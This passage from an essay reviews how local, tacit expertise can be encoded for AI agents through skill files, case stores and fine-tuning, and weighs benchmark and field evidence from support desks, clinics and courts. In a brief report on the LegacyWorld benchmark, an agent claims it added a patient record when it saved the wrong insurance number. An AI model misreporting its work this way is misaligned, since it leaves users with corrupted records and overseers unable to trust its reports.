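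The supplier may know which fact matters but not know that fact about a particular farmer. Li and Zhao call this a suspension. The agent then has a definite question to look up or ask someone, such as "Has Dunn promised the grain to anyone?" In Li and Zhao's example, a support worker keeps sympathising with a customer who only wants to know the amount of a refund. For an AI system in that job, "Pass the case on if you can't tell whether the customer wants sympathy or a figure" is a much clearer instruction than "Pass complex cases to a human", because nobody has defined "complex".

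The supplier can use the RESULT entry to tell which of two kinds of correction to make. If growers with small bank loans pay anyway, the supplier only has to adjust the rule about who has first claim. If a grower with no loans fails to pay because his partner has left the business, the supplier has to add a new question to the form.

How long should the supplier keep looking for new questions? If T cases in a row have revealed none, then with 95 per cent confidence

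chance that the next case reveals one ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/T)

After 30 such cases, the chance could still be as high as 9.5 per cent, and it takes 59 to lower the limit to 5 per cent. The formula assumes that cases are independent and keep coming from the same mix. A drought would break both assumptions. The formula also assumes that people report failures, and Li and Zhao warn that a form with names and dates on it may discourage them, so that the rules look settled when staff have only stopped reporting failures.

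Li and Zhao offer worked examples and a logical argument, but no experiment. They argue that if a rule records only when it applies, its user can't tell a known exception from a case where they need to ask. They propose testing whether AI systems and people make fewer mistakes with the completed forms than with the original rules. There is better evidence for the parts they build on. The critical decision method, which also starts from difficult incidents, worked well with the neonatal nurses. Li and Zhao also cite work by Cho and colleagues in which language models extracted useful tacit knowledge from experts' behaviour.

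Hindsight can mislead the manager. After Marsh fails to pay, she can find a dozen ways in which he differed from other growers, and the bank loan is only the most plausible explanation. The supplier would have to check it against other growers with loans. The form also has no good place for her unease about Pryce. Li and Zhao accept that people can't put every kind of expertise into words.

### Where to keep what the manager knows

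The supplier can give an agent this knowledge in several forms, which differ in how much data they need and how easy they are to correct.

| Form | What it takes to make | Can the manager check it? | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in every prompt | A page of writing | Yes, by reading it | Edit the page |
| Skill file | A page of writing, or a recorded demonstration | Yes, by reading it | Edit the file |
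| Retrieved past cases | A log of decisions with their context | She can read each case, but not how the model will use it | Add, correct or delete cases |
| Fine-tuned weights | Often thousands of decisions | Only by testing | Retrain, then check that nothing else got worse |
| Learned reward model | Many comparisons between pairs of answers | Only by testing the scores | Collect more comparisons and retrain, along with any model trained on the scores |

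A prompt that contains every rule in the office soon becomes long, and most of it is irrelevant to any one task. Skill files reduce this problem. In Anthropic's version, the agent at first sees only each skill's name and a description of up to 200 characters, and reads the rest if the description seems to fit. If a skill is described as covering "overdue accounts" but Dunn asks "can I get diesel Thursday", the agent may never open the file.

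The supplier's skill file might contain these instructions:

> Use this when a customer with an invoice more than 60 days late asks for anything on credit.
>
> 1. Find out when the customer's main income next arrives. For wheat this is usually September. For milk it is monthly, so this exception doesn't apply.
> 2. Check the call log to see whether the customer rang before the invoice was due.
> 3. Ask whether anyone else has first claim on the income.
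> 4. If the customer rang early and the income is free, propose credit until the end of the month in which it arrives.
> 5. If any answer is missing, ask for it. If the answers conflict, pass the case to the manager.

This is much better than "be lenient before harvest", and Ryle would still object that someone has to recognise when the answers conflict.

An AI agent can work from past cases, so nobody has to state a rule. It looks up similar decisions, adapts them to the new request and later adds the outcome to its stored cases. But the cases have to be similar in the ways that matter, and a search based on the old files would get this wrong by offering Pryce as the closest match to Dunn.

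Fine-tuning suits judgement that people can't state, as the models trained on journal tiers showed. But those models needed thousands of examples per field, and the supplier has far fewer exceptions to learn from. A skill file with a store of well-described cases is probably the supplier's best option for now. Another advantage is that the manager can read the file and object to it.

Written files don't always help. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes conflicting studies of the files that programmers write to tell agents about a project. In one study the files cut an agent's running time by 28 per cent, while in another they lowered its success rate and raised its costs by more than 20 per cent. Bakal attributes the conflict to how people organise the files, and favours small skills that each cover one action and include the relevant tools, limits and checks. Engineers at Yahoo,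 where Bakal works, have 87 of these skills. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers estimated that the skills saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week. This suggests the skills are useful, but it can't show whether the agents made better decisions.

### How well do skills from recordings work?

*Work2Skill* (2026) reports the most direct test of turning demonstrations into skill files. People performed 350 computer tasks while a program recorded the screen, the mouse and keyboard input, and the names of the buttons they pressed when the software supplied them. The demonstrations averaged about two minutes on one set of tasks and 80 seconds on the other. The researchers kept only the complete, successful ones.

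An agent then wrote a skill from each demonstration. It could look at any image or stretch of video, and go back to check an unclear step after it had started writing. Its instructions were to replace details such as a particular date with general descriptions, and to keep the rules, the order of dependent steps and the final checks. Four models attempted the tasks with and without the skills. Each task was scored from 0 to 100, with partial credit.

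| Model | 64 office and everyday tasks (MyPCBench) | 286 general computer tasks (OSWorld-Verified) | 64 changed versions of the MyPCBench tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +10.54 | +7.50 | +8.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +4.67 | +3.11 | +3.93 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +6.18 | +3.84 | +8.64 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +9.84 | +5.93 | +8.45 |

In the first two columns, each model attempted the same task that a person had just demonstrated, so it was working from notes on a correct solution. The last column is a better guide to whether the skills are reusable, because it shows results on changed versions of the tasks. These kept the same application but altered details, such as the destination, date and seat preference in a flight booking. Most of the improvement carried over, and for one model it was larger. However, GPT-5.5's rate of complete success rose by only 9 percentage points on the changed tasks, compared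 with 25 on the originals. The experiment didn't test the skills in different software or a different workplace.

The results depended on the quality of the recording and on which model wrote the skill. GPT-5.5 completed 48 per cent of the MyPCBench tasks in full when the recording included the keyboard log, and 27 per cent when it did not. It gained only about 1 point from skills written by the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

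*LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) compared instructions written by experts with instructions that a model wrote from recordings. It used 28 tasks in Windows programs, many of them old programs of the kind found in dental surgeries, clinics and accounts offices. For each task, a model watched one video of an expert and wrote step-by-step instructions, which nobody corrected. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 tasks correctly (78.6 per cent) with the experts' instructions and 14 (50.0 per cent) with those from the videos. Three other models did 18 to 25 percentage points worse with the instructions from the videos, and the remaining two completed hardly any tasks with either set.

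Each model tried each task only once per set of instructions, so the exact figures are unreliable, but four drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The videos had no keyboard log, which may explain part of the gap, given the effect of removing that log in *Work2Skill*.

Jiang and colleagues got the opposite result. They gave GPT-5 mini, a small model, skills made from a recording of one successful demonstration of each type of task, and tested it on other tasks of the same type. It solved 18.57 per cent of them with skills based on the team's task outlines, 14.29 per cent with the best alternative way of summarising the recording, and 8.57 per cent with no skill. With skills written by experts, it solved only 10.00 per cent, although those skills covered far more of what a good skill should contain. The expert skills had to cover a whole family of tasks, whereas the experts in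 *LegacyWorld* wrote instructions for the exact task. The small model may have struggled to pick out what it needed, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

All three studies mainly measure how well an agent follows a procedure. In one *Work2Skill* task, the agent had to book a table for ten and deal with three fallback restaurants before confirming. The better skill included a reminder to do this, and the score was 100 instead of 55. The task required care and a good memory, but the request had stated what to do. None of the studies tests whether an agent can tell which of two requests to refuse when both call for the same clicks.

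*LegacyWorld* comes closest, because it records whether an agent that can't finish a task stops without doing damage. One agent reported that it had added a new patient, but it had saved the wrong insurance number. Reintjes and colleagues count that as worse than giving up and leaving the records unchanged. GPT-5.4 never left a bad record, but it completed only one task in 28 with either set of instructions. Similarly, a credit agent that referred every farmer to the manager would be safe but of little use.

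### Can models follow rules they have never seen?

Even a perfect skill file works only if the model applies it. The harvest rule is a hard case because the agent has to set aside most published advice on credit, which would favour refusing a customer who is 70 days late.

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,899 tasks to test whether models can learn from material they are given. Experts wrote material that models couldn't have learned in training, such as the complete legal system of an invented country, a new programming language or an altered technical standard. The model had to use this material, for example to decide a case under the invented laws. Without the material, one model solved fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks. With it, ten leading models solved 17.2 per cent on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent. Models often failed because they ignored the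 material.

Models scored lowest, at 11.8 per cent, on tasks where they had to work out a rule from data or predict how a simulated system would behave. So they were more likely to succeed when someone had stated the rule. That favours a skill file over past cases, at least where the manager can state what she does. The scores are a poor guide to how often today's models would fail, because they date from February 2026 and several generations of models have appeared since. The supplier's skill file is also much shorter than the test material, which averaged about 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

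### Testing on the exceptions

The supplier should keep last summer's decisions out of the skill file and the case store, then check whether the agent reaches the same ones. The overall agreement rate would be a weak test. If the manager said yes to 90 late payers out of 100, an agent that always says yes would agree with her 90 per cent of the time without having learned anything about farmers like Pryce.

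A better test includes plenty of exceptions and changes one fact at a time. The supplier could change the wheat farm in Dunn's request to a dairy, then restore the wheat and add that the grain is promised to a bank. The agent's answer should change both times, but it should stay the same if his acreage changes slightly. The supplier could also delete the entry for his phone call, in which case the agent should ask about it. Li and Zhao suggest counting wrong actions, questions the agent should have asked, and cases it passed on needlessly. The supplier needs all three counts because reducing one can increase another.

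It should also check the accounts afterwards, as *LegacyWorld* does. An agent could correctly refuse Pryce and still leave the hold off his account.

The small number of cases limits what the results can show. If the agent gets 18 out of 20 exceptions right, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent. The manager's decisions aren't a perfect standard, so the supplier should also look at the October payments where they're available, though there won't be any for anyone she refused.

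### Corrections and forgetting

The file will need updating because it will contain mistakes and the district will change. When a skill leads to an error, OpenAI suggests that the user ask Codex to add the correction to the skill. If a new recording overlaps with an existing skill, Claude proposes changes to that skill, which the user can accept or dismiss.

Over several years this can produce a long list of special cases. XCON was expensive to maintain for a similar reason. A language model makes it easier to add rules than to notice that two of them conflict. Li and Zhao's distinction between adjusting a rule and adding a new question would help, as would keeping the test cases and rerunning them after every edit.

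Agents can also make corrections themselves. Researchers call this continual learning, meaning that a system improves from experience and keeps what it learned before. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) distinguishes between changing the model's weights and changing only what the system stores outside the model, such as notes, skills and past cases. Changing the weights risks catastrophic forgetting, a problem known since 1989, in which training on a new task damages performance on an old one. For example, a model fine-tuned on cases from dairy farms might get worse at cases from wheat farms. Changing notes leaves the weights intact, but an agent can still overwrite a good note with a bad one.

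The benchmark has 120 jobs in 89 professional roles. Each job has five levels, and later levels draw on what the agent learned earlier, for example about a tool or a user's preferences. The agent can keep notes and skills but can't change its weights, and it must pass each level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 47.7 per cent of all 600 levels and finished 23.3 per cent of the jobs.

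Those figures understate its performance, because failing one level also counts as failing every later one. It finished 28 jobs, so it must have failed exactly once in each of the other 92. It passed 286 of the 378 levels it reached, or about 76 per cent.

The benchmark also compares agents that get one attempt at each level with agents that get feedback after a failure and can try again. Feedback and the second attempt together raised the share of levels cleared by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 systems. Some of that gain comes from fixing the current task rather than remembering the lesson for later ones. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) is better designed to separate the two. Agents work through five series of 100 tasks and can write or revise skills after feedback on each task. The study compares their performance with that of agents doing the same tasks independently, so any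 difference should reflect what the agents carried forward.

### Expiry dates, and when to ask

A rule can go out of date before anyone notices a mistake and corrects it. The harvest rule, for example, depends on merchants paying growers after the harvest. Each rule in the skill file could therefore list the person responsible for it, the condition it depends on, and an expiry date. For the harvest rule, 1 May would be sensible because it leaves time to check the condition before the June requests arrive. If nobody renews the rule, the agent goes back to the written policy and refers exceptions to a person.

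The agent also needs a rule for when to ask. Li and Zhao would have it ask whenever it can't reliably find a fact that the decision depends on. The supplier can go further and work out what the answer is worth. Suppose it makes £300 on a diesel order if the farmer pays and loses £2,000 if he doesn't. Giving credit is then worthwhile only if the chance of default is below

300 / (300 + 2,000) = 13 per cent

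In the earlier example, half of the 200 late payers had a good reason that wasn't in their files. Five per cent of that half default, compared with 40 per cent of the rest. An agent with only the files faces an average default risk of 22.5 per cent and should refuse everyone, which earns nothing. If it rings each farmer and finds out who had a good reason, it can give credit to only those farmers. It then makes an average of £185 on each of them (0.95 × £300 − 0.05 × £2,000), or £92.50 for every farmer it rings.

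So a phone call is worth making if it costs less than £92.50, and a ten-minute call costs far less than that. Asking about Dunn's acreage would be a waste of time, because no likely answer would move the risk across 13 per cent. This calculation assumes that farmers tell the truth. If half of those without a good reason invented one, then out of every 200 farmers the agent would give credit to 100 with a good reason and 50 without, and would lose money on the group.

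## Does learned judgement hold up in real work?

An AI agent that matches the credit manager's past decisions may still do little good once clerks have to use it and farmers respond to it. Most field evidence on this comes from customer support and clinics, where people make the decisions with advice from a model.

### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by online chat for a large American software company. During the study, 1,636 of them received an assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models. It suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents, and staff could ignore it. The assistant's developer had fine-tuned the model on past chats labelled with how each one turned out and whether a top performer had handled it.

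The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because it could train only a few people at a time. This let researchers compare how people's work changed when they got the tool with how their colleagues' work changed over the same months without it. The comparison is fair only if both groups' work would have changed in the same way without the tool. But managers chose who went first, and they might have picked people who were about to improve anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect from the date each team, rather than each person, started using the assistant, and again found a gain.

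On average, staff with the assistant solved 15 per cent more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth solved 36 per cent more. The most skilled fifth solved no more per hour, and their share of problems solved and customer satisfaction were slightly lower. Staff with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience without it.

The assistant seems to have spread the top performers' habits. The similarity between the best and weakest workers' chats rose from 0.55 without the assistant to 0.61 with it, on a scale where 1 means the chats have the same meaning. The weaker workers' writing changed more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because a change in customers' questions would also change what staff write.

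When the assistant broke down for a few minutes or hours, staff on average still finished chats faster than before they had the tool, which suggests they had not merely been copying its suggestions. The gain during breakdowns was small after one month of use and larger after three. It appeared among staff who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. However, breakdowns were rare and didn't happen at random, and the researchers could measure only how long these chats lasted, not whether they solved the problem.

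### Know-how or good wording?

The best support workers tend to ask more questions before diagnosing a problem. A model trained on their chats could pass this habit on without anyone having described it, which would be a transfer of tacit knowledge. But the assistant also supplied friendly phrases, better English and links to the right page of the manual, and any of these could make a new worker faster. Chats about the most common problems became about 10 per cent shorter, while those about fairly uncommon ones became 14 per cent shorter. The larger drop for uncommon problems would make sense if staff had trouble finding the right document for problems they seldom saw.

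The breakdowns show that people probably learned something lasting. They may have learned a better way to diagnose faults, or just memorized which page covers payroll tax. To tell these apart, researchers would have to give some workers only the links, others only the phrases, and others the whole tool.

In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a randomised experiment with a similar assistant at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba. In early 2024, the company randomly chose 2,895 of 5,940 fairly new support workers to get the assistant. Random choice makes the two groups alike on average, so researchers don't have to assume that both would have improved at the same rate without it. Workers with access identified the customer's problem 7.9 per cent faster, and their ratings out of five were 0.04 points higher. But their customers were just as likely as the other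 group's to come back with the same problem within three days.

This looks more like an improvement in service manners than in solutions. However, Alibaba's rules fixed which remedies staff could offer, so even a much better diagnosis might not have changed the remedy.

The tool raised customer ratings by an estimated 0.81 points for the weakest fifth of Alibaba's workers but lowered them by 0.28 for the strongest fifth, who also had slightly more repeat contacts. Ni and colleagues found that the strongest workers spent longer in other customers' chats and answered more slowly when they used the tool. The size of the weakest workers' gain is doubtful. Some of them had probably just had an unlucky month, and their ratings would have recovered without help, but the estimated gain equals the whole rise in their ratings, with no allowance for that recovery. The direction of the results matches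 the American study, in which the best workers also gained least.

Chat support is a favourable case for learning from records because the chat contains nearly everything the customer tells the worker, whereas farmers tell the credit manager things by telephone that the records don't include.

### Fitting a general model to clinics in Nairobi

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with three years of training and a year's internship. In 2019 and 2020 it built decision trees into its medical records software. Within a year, these and other improvements raised adherence to guidelines from 40 per cent to over 90 per cent. But the trees covered only some common conditions, much as the expert systems of the 1980s worked only in narrow areas.

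Penda then tried AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to check a clinician's notes during the visit (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the clinician may open, and red for a warning the clinician has to acknowledge, but the clinician makes every decision.

Penda used OpenAI's GPT-4o without fine-tuning it. All the local knowledge went into the prompt and the surrounding software. The prompt contained a summary of Kenyan guidelines, facts about Penda's clinics and patients, and examples of what deserved each colour. In response to staff feedback, Penda stopped the tool from asking for tests that its clinics couldn't do. Early versions also gave red warnings for gaps in a patient's history that were reasonable to point out but too common to fix in every visit, so Penda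 set a more lenient threshold.

The timing of the check also mattered. Penda had planned to run it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the treatment and felt awkward taking it back. The final version runs the check as soon as the clinician finishes a section of the notes. Penda learned this by testing the tool with clinicians, and nobody could have learned it from the guidelines.

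### Fewer errors, but are patients better off?

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics and compared 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors read the notes from a sample of these visits without knowing who had used the tool. In the main seven weeks, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. That is five or six fewer diagnostic errors and about seven fewer treatment errors per 100 visits.

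In the first month, before the main study, treatment errors had fallen by only 4 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its staff, and showed clinicians how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved warning fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool. For the others, whose warnings the software recorded but didn't show, it stayed at about 40 per cent. The gains therefore came from both the model and a good deal of management.

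The share of visits in which clinicians with the tool triggered a warning also fell, from 45 to 35 per cent. They may have become better clinicians or learned what to write to avoid a warning. The panel's ratings can't fully settle which, because the doctors saw only the notes, and two doctors who read the same notes often disagreed about whether they contained an error. OpenAI also paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

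Korom and colleagues found no clear benefit to patients. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of those whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3 per cent of the rest. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and Penda had reached fewer than four in ten patients.

To answer this question, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,347 of their patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated failure rate was lower with the tool, but the results were compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000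 patients to one more.

Experts again gave higher ratings to the notes of clinicians who had the tool. But the tool didn't change how often clinicians correctly prescribed antibiotics for fever, or how often they diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red warnings, and the experts judged 92 per cent of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed only a fifth of the warnings in full, and the experts thought the clinicians' response was justified in 28 per cent of cases. Some clinicians may have had reasons they didn't record in the notes, but that is unlikely to explain most of the responses the experts didn't think were justified.

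Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, which leaves little room to improve average outcomes. The researchers estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions. The tool can still matter a great deal to an individual patient. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent an infant home, and a specialist later confirmed that the child had a heart defect.

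### Do people still know something the algorithm doesn't?

In all these studies a person made the final decision. Keeping a person in that role improves accuracy only if they know something the model doesn't, and researchers have tested in several ways whether they do.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used past bail cases from New York to train a model to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. By their estimate, releasing defendants in order of predicted risk, lowest first, could have cut missed appearances by about a quarter without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by about 42 per cent without more missed appearances. To deal with selective labels, they used the fact that some judges release more defendants than others. They also found that a model trained to predict the judges' own decisions did better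 than the judges, as Goldberg had found with psychologists. This suggests that what the judges noticed in court, beyond what was in the files, mostly made their decisions worse.

A retrospective comparison like this estimates what a rule could achieve if everyone followed it, but real judges may not. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a field study in which judges who received risk scores still gave lenient sentences to young defendants with high scores, and used the scores less over time. The expected gains in public safety didn't appear. In a randomised trial of another score, for pretrial decisions, giving judges the score had little effect on what they decided.

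More recent work also casts doubt on how much information judges use from each case. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees with a few cues can predict bail decisions accurately. This makes the judges easy to copy, whether or not their decisions are right.

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) studied how emergency doctors decide which patients to test for a heart attack, using a model that predicted which tests would find something. Doctors tested many patients the model rated low-risk, and those tests rarely found anything. They also left untested many patients it rated high-risk, some of whom later had heart attacks or died.

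The doctors might have had good reasons not to test that weren't in the records, such as a patient being too frail for treatment. To check, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared shifts when doctors happened to test more people with shifts when they tested fewer. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts with more testing were less likely to die. So at least some of the untested patients should have had the test, whatever the doctors knew about them.

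### A test for remaining expertise

Like Goldberg's psychologists, an expert can be less accurate than a model overall and still know something the model doesn't capture. Combining the two might then be more accurate than using the model alone.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for this:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded facts are the same, or nearly so, such as Dunn and Pryce.
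2. Measure the error in the expert's predictions across all the pairs.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two predictions, then measure the error again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times and calculate

τ = share of the shuffled versions in which the expert does at least as well as in reality

(counting half of any ties). If the expert uses only what is on file, swapping predictions between identical files shouldn't tend to make them less accurate. A very small τ suggests that the expert knows something that isn't on file. Suppose that in each of ten pairs one farmer paid and the other didn't, and the manager correctly predicted which in nine of them. Coin tosses would get at least nine right in only 11 of 1,024 equally likely arrangements, or about 1 per cent.

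The supplier would have to know what happened to both farmers in each pair, which means giving Pryce credit as well. The two farmers must also have closely matched files, because if Dunn's showed one fewer late payment than Pryce's, the manager might be responding to that.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. A standard risk score based on nine facts was arguably more accurate than the doctors at identifying who needed a hospital bed, but the doctors' decisions contained information that the score lacked. The test doesn't show what that information was, or whether a model given the doctors' notes could have found it.

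Newer studies give some idea of what people still add. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes college advisers who work with an algorithm. They decide how to help students partly based on what the students tell them, which is information the algorithm doesn't have. Much of the advisers' advantage comes from asking students questions, which an AI agent could also learn to do.

In *Edustories* (2026), education experts and language models predicted how teachers' handling of real classroom problems had turned out. The experts were right 57 to 64 per cent of the time, and the best model, the fairly small Qwen-3-30B, was right 58 per cent of the time. The experts tended to mistake failures for short-term successes, while the models had trouble telling short-term from lasting success. A stronger model might well do better, so these results are weak evidence of a lasting human advantage.

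### When extra knowledge changes nothing

What the expert knows may also be useless for the decision at hand. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, argue that consulting an expert, like ringing a farmer, is worthwhile only if the answer could change the decision. They measure this by what they call boundary regret:

boundary regret = value of the best action, given what the expert adds − value of the model's original choice, given the same

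The supplier stood to gain £300 if a farmer repaid and lose £2,000 if he defaulted, so it should have refused anyone whose risk of default was above 13 per cent. If the model put a farmer's risk at 40 per cent and the manager's telephone call lowered the estimate to 20 per cent, she improved the prediction a lot, but the supplier should still have refused him, so the call was worth nothing. If her call lowered the estimate for another farmer from 15 to 10 per cent, the supplier should have accepted him, and her information was worth 0.9 × £300 − 0.1 × £2,000, or £70.

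Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, using readings from five radiologists and a type of image classifier introduced in 2017. On average, the readings considerably improved the classifier's predictions. When a missed disease and a false alarm counted as equally bad, the readings that improved a prediction most also tended to be worth most. But when avoiding a false alarm mattered five times as much as catching a disease, the radiologist's opinion was worth nothing in 97 per cent of the cases where the radiologist and the classifier disagreed most.

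The supplier should therefore send the manager the cases that the model puts near 13 per cent and where she might have news of the farmer, rather than the cases on which she and the model disagree most. This works only if the model's estimates are roughly right. The method also can't choose among the June farmers, because their files look alike.

### Moving to another site

A model that works where its developers trained it may do much worse elsewhere. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested a program that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Its maker, Epic, had reported that the program ranked a patient who later developed sepsis above one who didn't 76 to 83 per cent of the time. At the University of Michigan's hospital, it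 did so 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. The program missed two-thirds of the Michigan patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18 per cent of all hospital stays.

Conditions can also change at a single site. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Michigan hospital had switched off the same program in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and caused false alerts.

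A model can do worse at a new site because it has learned a cue that works only at the original one. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained an image model on X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia was far more common in one set than in the other, and similar models could identify almost perfectly which system an X-ray came from. The hospital system was therefore a good predictor of the diagnosis. On new X-rays from the same two systems, the model ranked a patient with pneumonia above one without it 93 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent at a third system.

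A general language model with local instructions should be easier to move to a new site, since staff can read the instructions and change them. The Penda trial offers some support. The estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, and the effect seemed to vary little between them, though each clinic's estimate was very imprecise. But one organisation runs all 16 with the same software and protocols, so the trial can't show how well the tool would work in a rural public hospital, where it might recommend tests that nobody can carry out.

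For the clinicians without the tool, Penda ran AI Consult in the background and hid the results. The supplier could test its credit agent cheaply in a new district the same way. If it opened a branch among dairy farmers, the agent could record what it would have decided for a year while a local manager made the actual decisions. If the agent proposed waiting until September for one of the farmers, the supplier would see the mistake without having lent him anything.

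## Will practitioners keep producing and sharing local knowledge?

The supplier's agent depends on the credit manager recording what she hears on the phone, and after she retires someone else will have to keep learning about the farmers. People may put less effort into recording and learning if their employer gets all the benefit, or if an agent has taken over the junior job where they would have learned.

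### Who should own the café?

Hayek wanted the person on the spot to decide because local knowledge couldn't reach anyone else. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens if AI makes that knowledge available to others. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café franchiser and the people who run two of its cafés. Each of them first decides how much effort to put into learning, for example finding out what the neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify this effort in advance. They then bargain over the income, and a manager gets a larger share if she could earn more without the others.

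A manager who owns her café and its ovens can keep using what she has learned if she falls out with the franchiser. This strengthens her bargaining position and gives her more reason to learn. If the franchiser owns the café, she would have nowhere to use her knowledge after she left. As long as nobody can transfer the managers' knowledge, the franchiser can't run either café without its manager, so owning the cafés gives it no extra reason to invest. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig prove that, in this case, the two managers and the franchiser are better off in total if the managers own the cafés.

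If AI can put the managers' knowledge into a form that headquarters can own, headquarters can plan both cafés together. In the model, central ownership is then certain to be better if

λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is how many times more valuable a manager's extra learning becomes when headquarters runs both cafés together, and α is the fraction of its value she could get without headquarters. If she could get a fifth of it alone, α is 0.2 and λ has to be above 1.6. Headquarters must also be able to keep track of everything. With 100 cafés and the same α, λ has to be above about 12 if headquarters can handle only 10 of them, but only above about 1.2 if AI lets it handle all 100.

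For truly local knowledge, λ may be close to 1. If a national chain bought the farm supplier, its head office could combine every branch's fertiliser orders, but knowing that Dunn rings early wouldn't help any other branch.

The formula also leaves out what many workers fear most, which is that headquarters will copy their judgement into an AI system and dismiss them. Whenever the formula holds, the manager has more reason to learn under central ownership, because she gets a share of the gains from coordination. But that result depends on the model's assumption that headquarters can't use her learning unless she stays. If headquarters can use it without her, it doesn't have to share anything, and she has little reason to learn more. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do warn in their conclusion that people may lose bargaining power and invest less in their skills.

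### Has control moved to headquarters?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from older technology. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart used a satellite network to decide centrally what each store should stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. These changes fit the model, but they had other causes too, and a company can take decisions away from its shops without learning what their managers knew.

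Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list conditions that still favour local control. People may read faces and voices better than machines do, as when the manager hears strain in Pryce's voice. They may also cope better with rare cases. Some decisions have to be made faster than a message can travel, and even AI systems can't plan for every contingency in advance. Laws on privacy, competition or professional licensing may keep decisions with particular people, and the public may prefer a human judge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these conditions to matter less as AI improves.

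Goldfarb points out in a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, that much tacit knowledge is already at headquarters. A franchiser knows about marketing and supply chains, while many of a franchised café's own decisions follow the franchise manual. AI could give the café's owner the forecasting and stock control that once required a large company, and she might then leave the franchise. This depends on AI being widely available, which Goldfarb expects if several developers keep competing.

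Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that the argument can favour the cafés over headquarters when headquarters' knowledge becomes easy to copy. They still favour headquarters where the cafés depend heavily on one another. Neither side tests which kind of knowledge AI is making easier to copy.

### Buying expertise by the hour

AI developers already pay practitioners to teach and grade models. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists for tasks such as writing model answers or scoring rubrics. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters offering attorneys that rate for work with no client involved. This is an advertised rate for one profession, so most contributors may earn much less.

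The market is large. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, puts Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, about 91 per cent of it from companies that build AI models. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, which would be about $410 million in six months.

In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), writes that Mercor now also sells its services to other businesses, and that the clearest picture of valuable work "lives inside enterprises". This is a sales pitch, but it fits the problem at the farm supplier. Outside experts can write down general knowledge at home, as a lawyer can with law, but they don't know which local farmers ring early.

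This also affects people's bargaining power. A lawyer who turns down the $400 can expect another lawyer to accept it, so refusing does little to protect the profession. The credit manager has more bargaining power because they have no such competitor.

### Recording people at work

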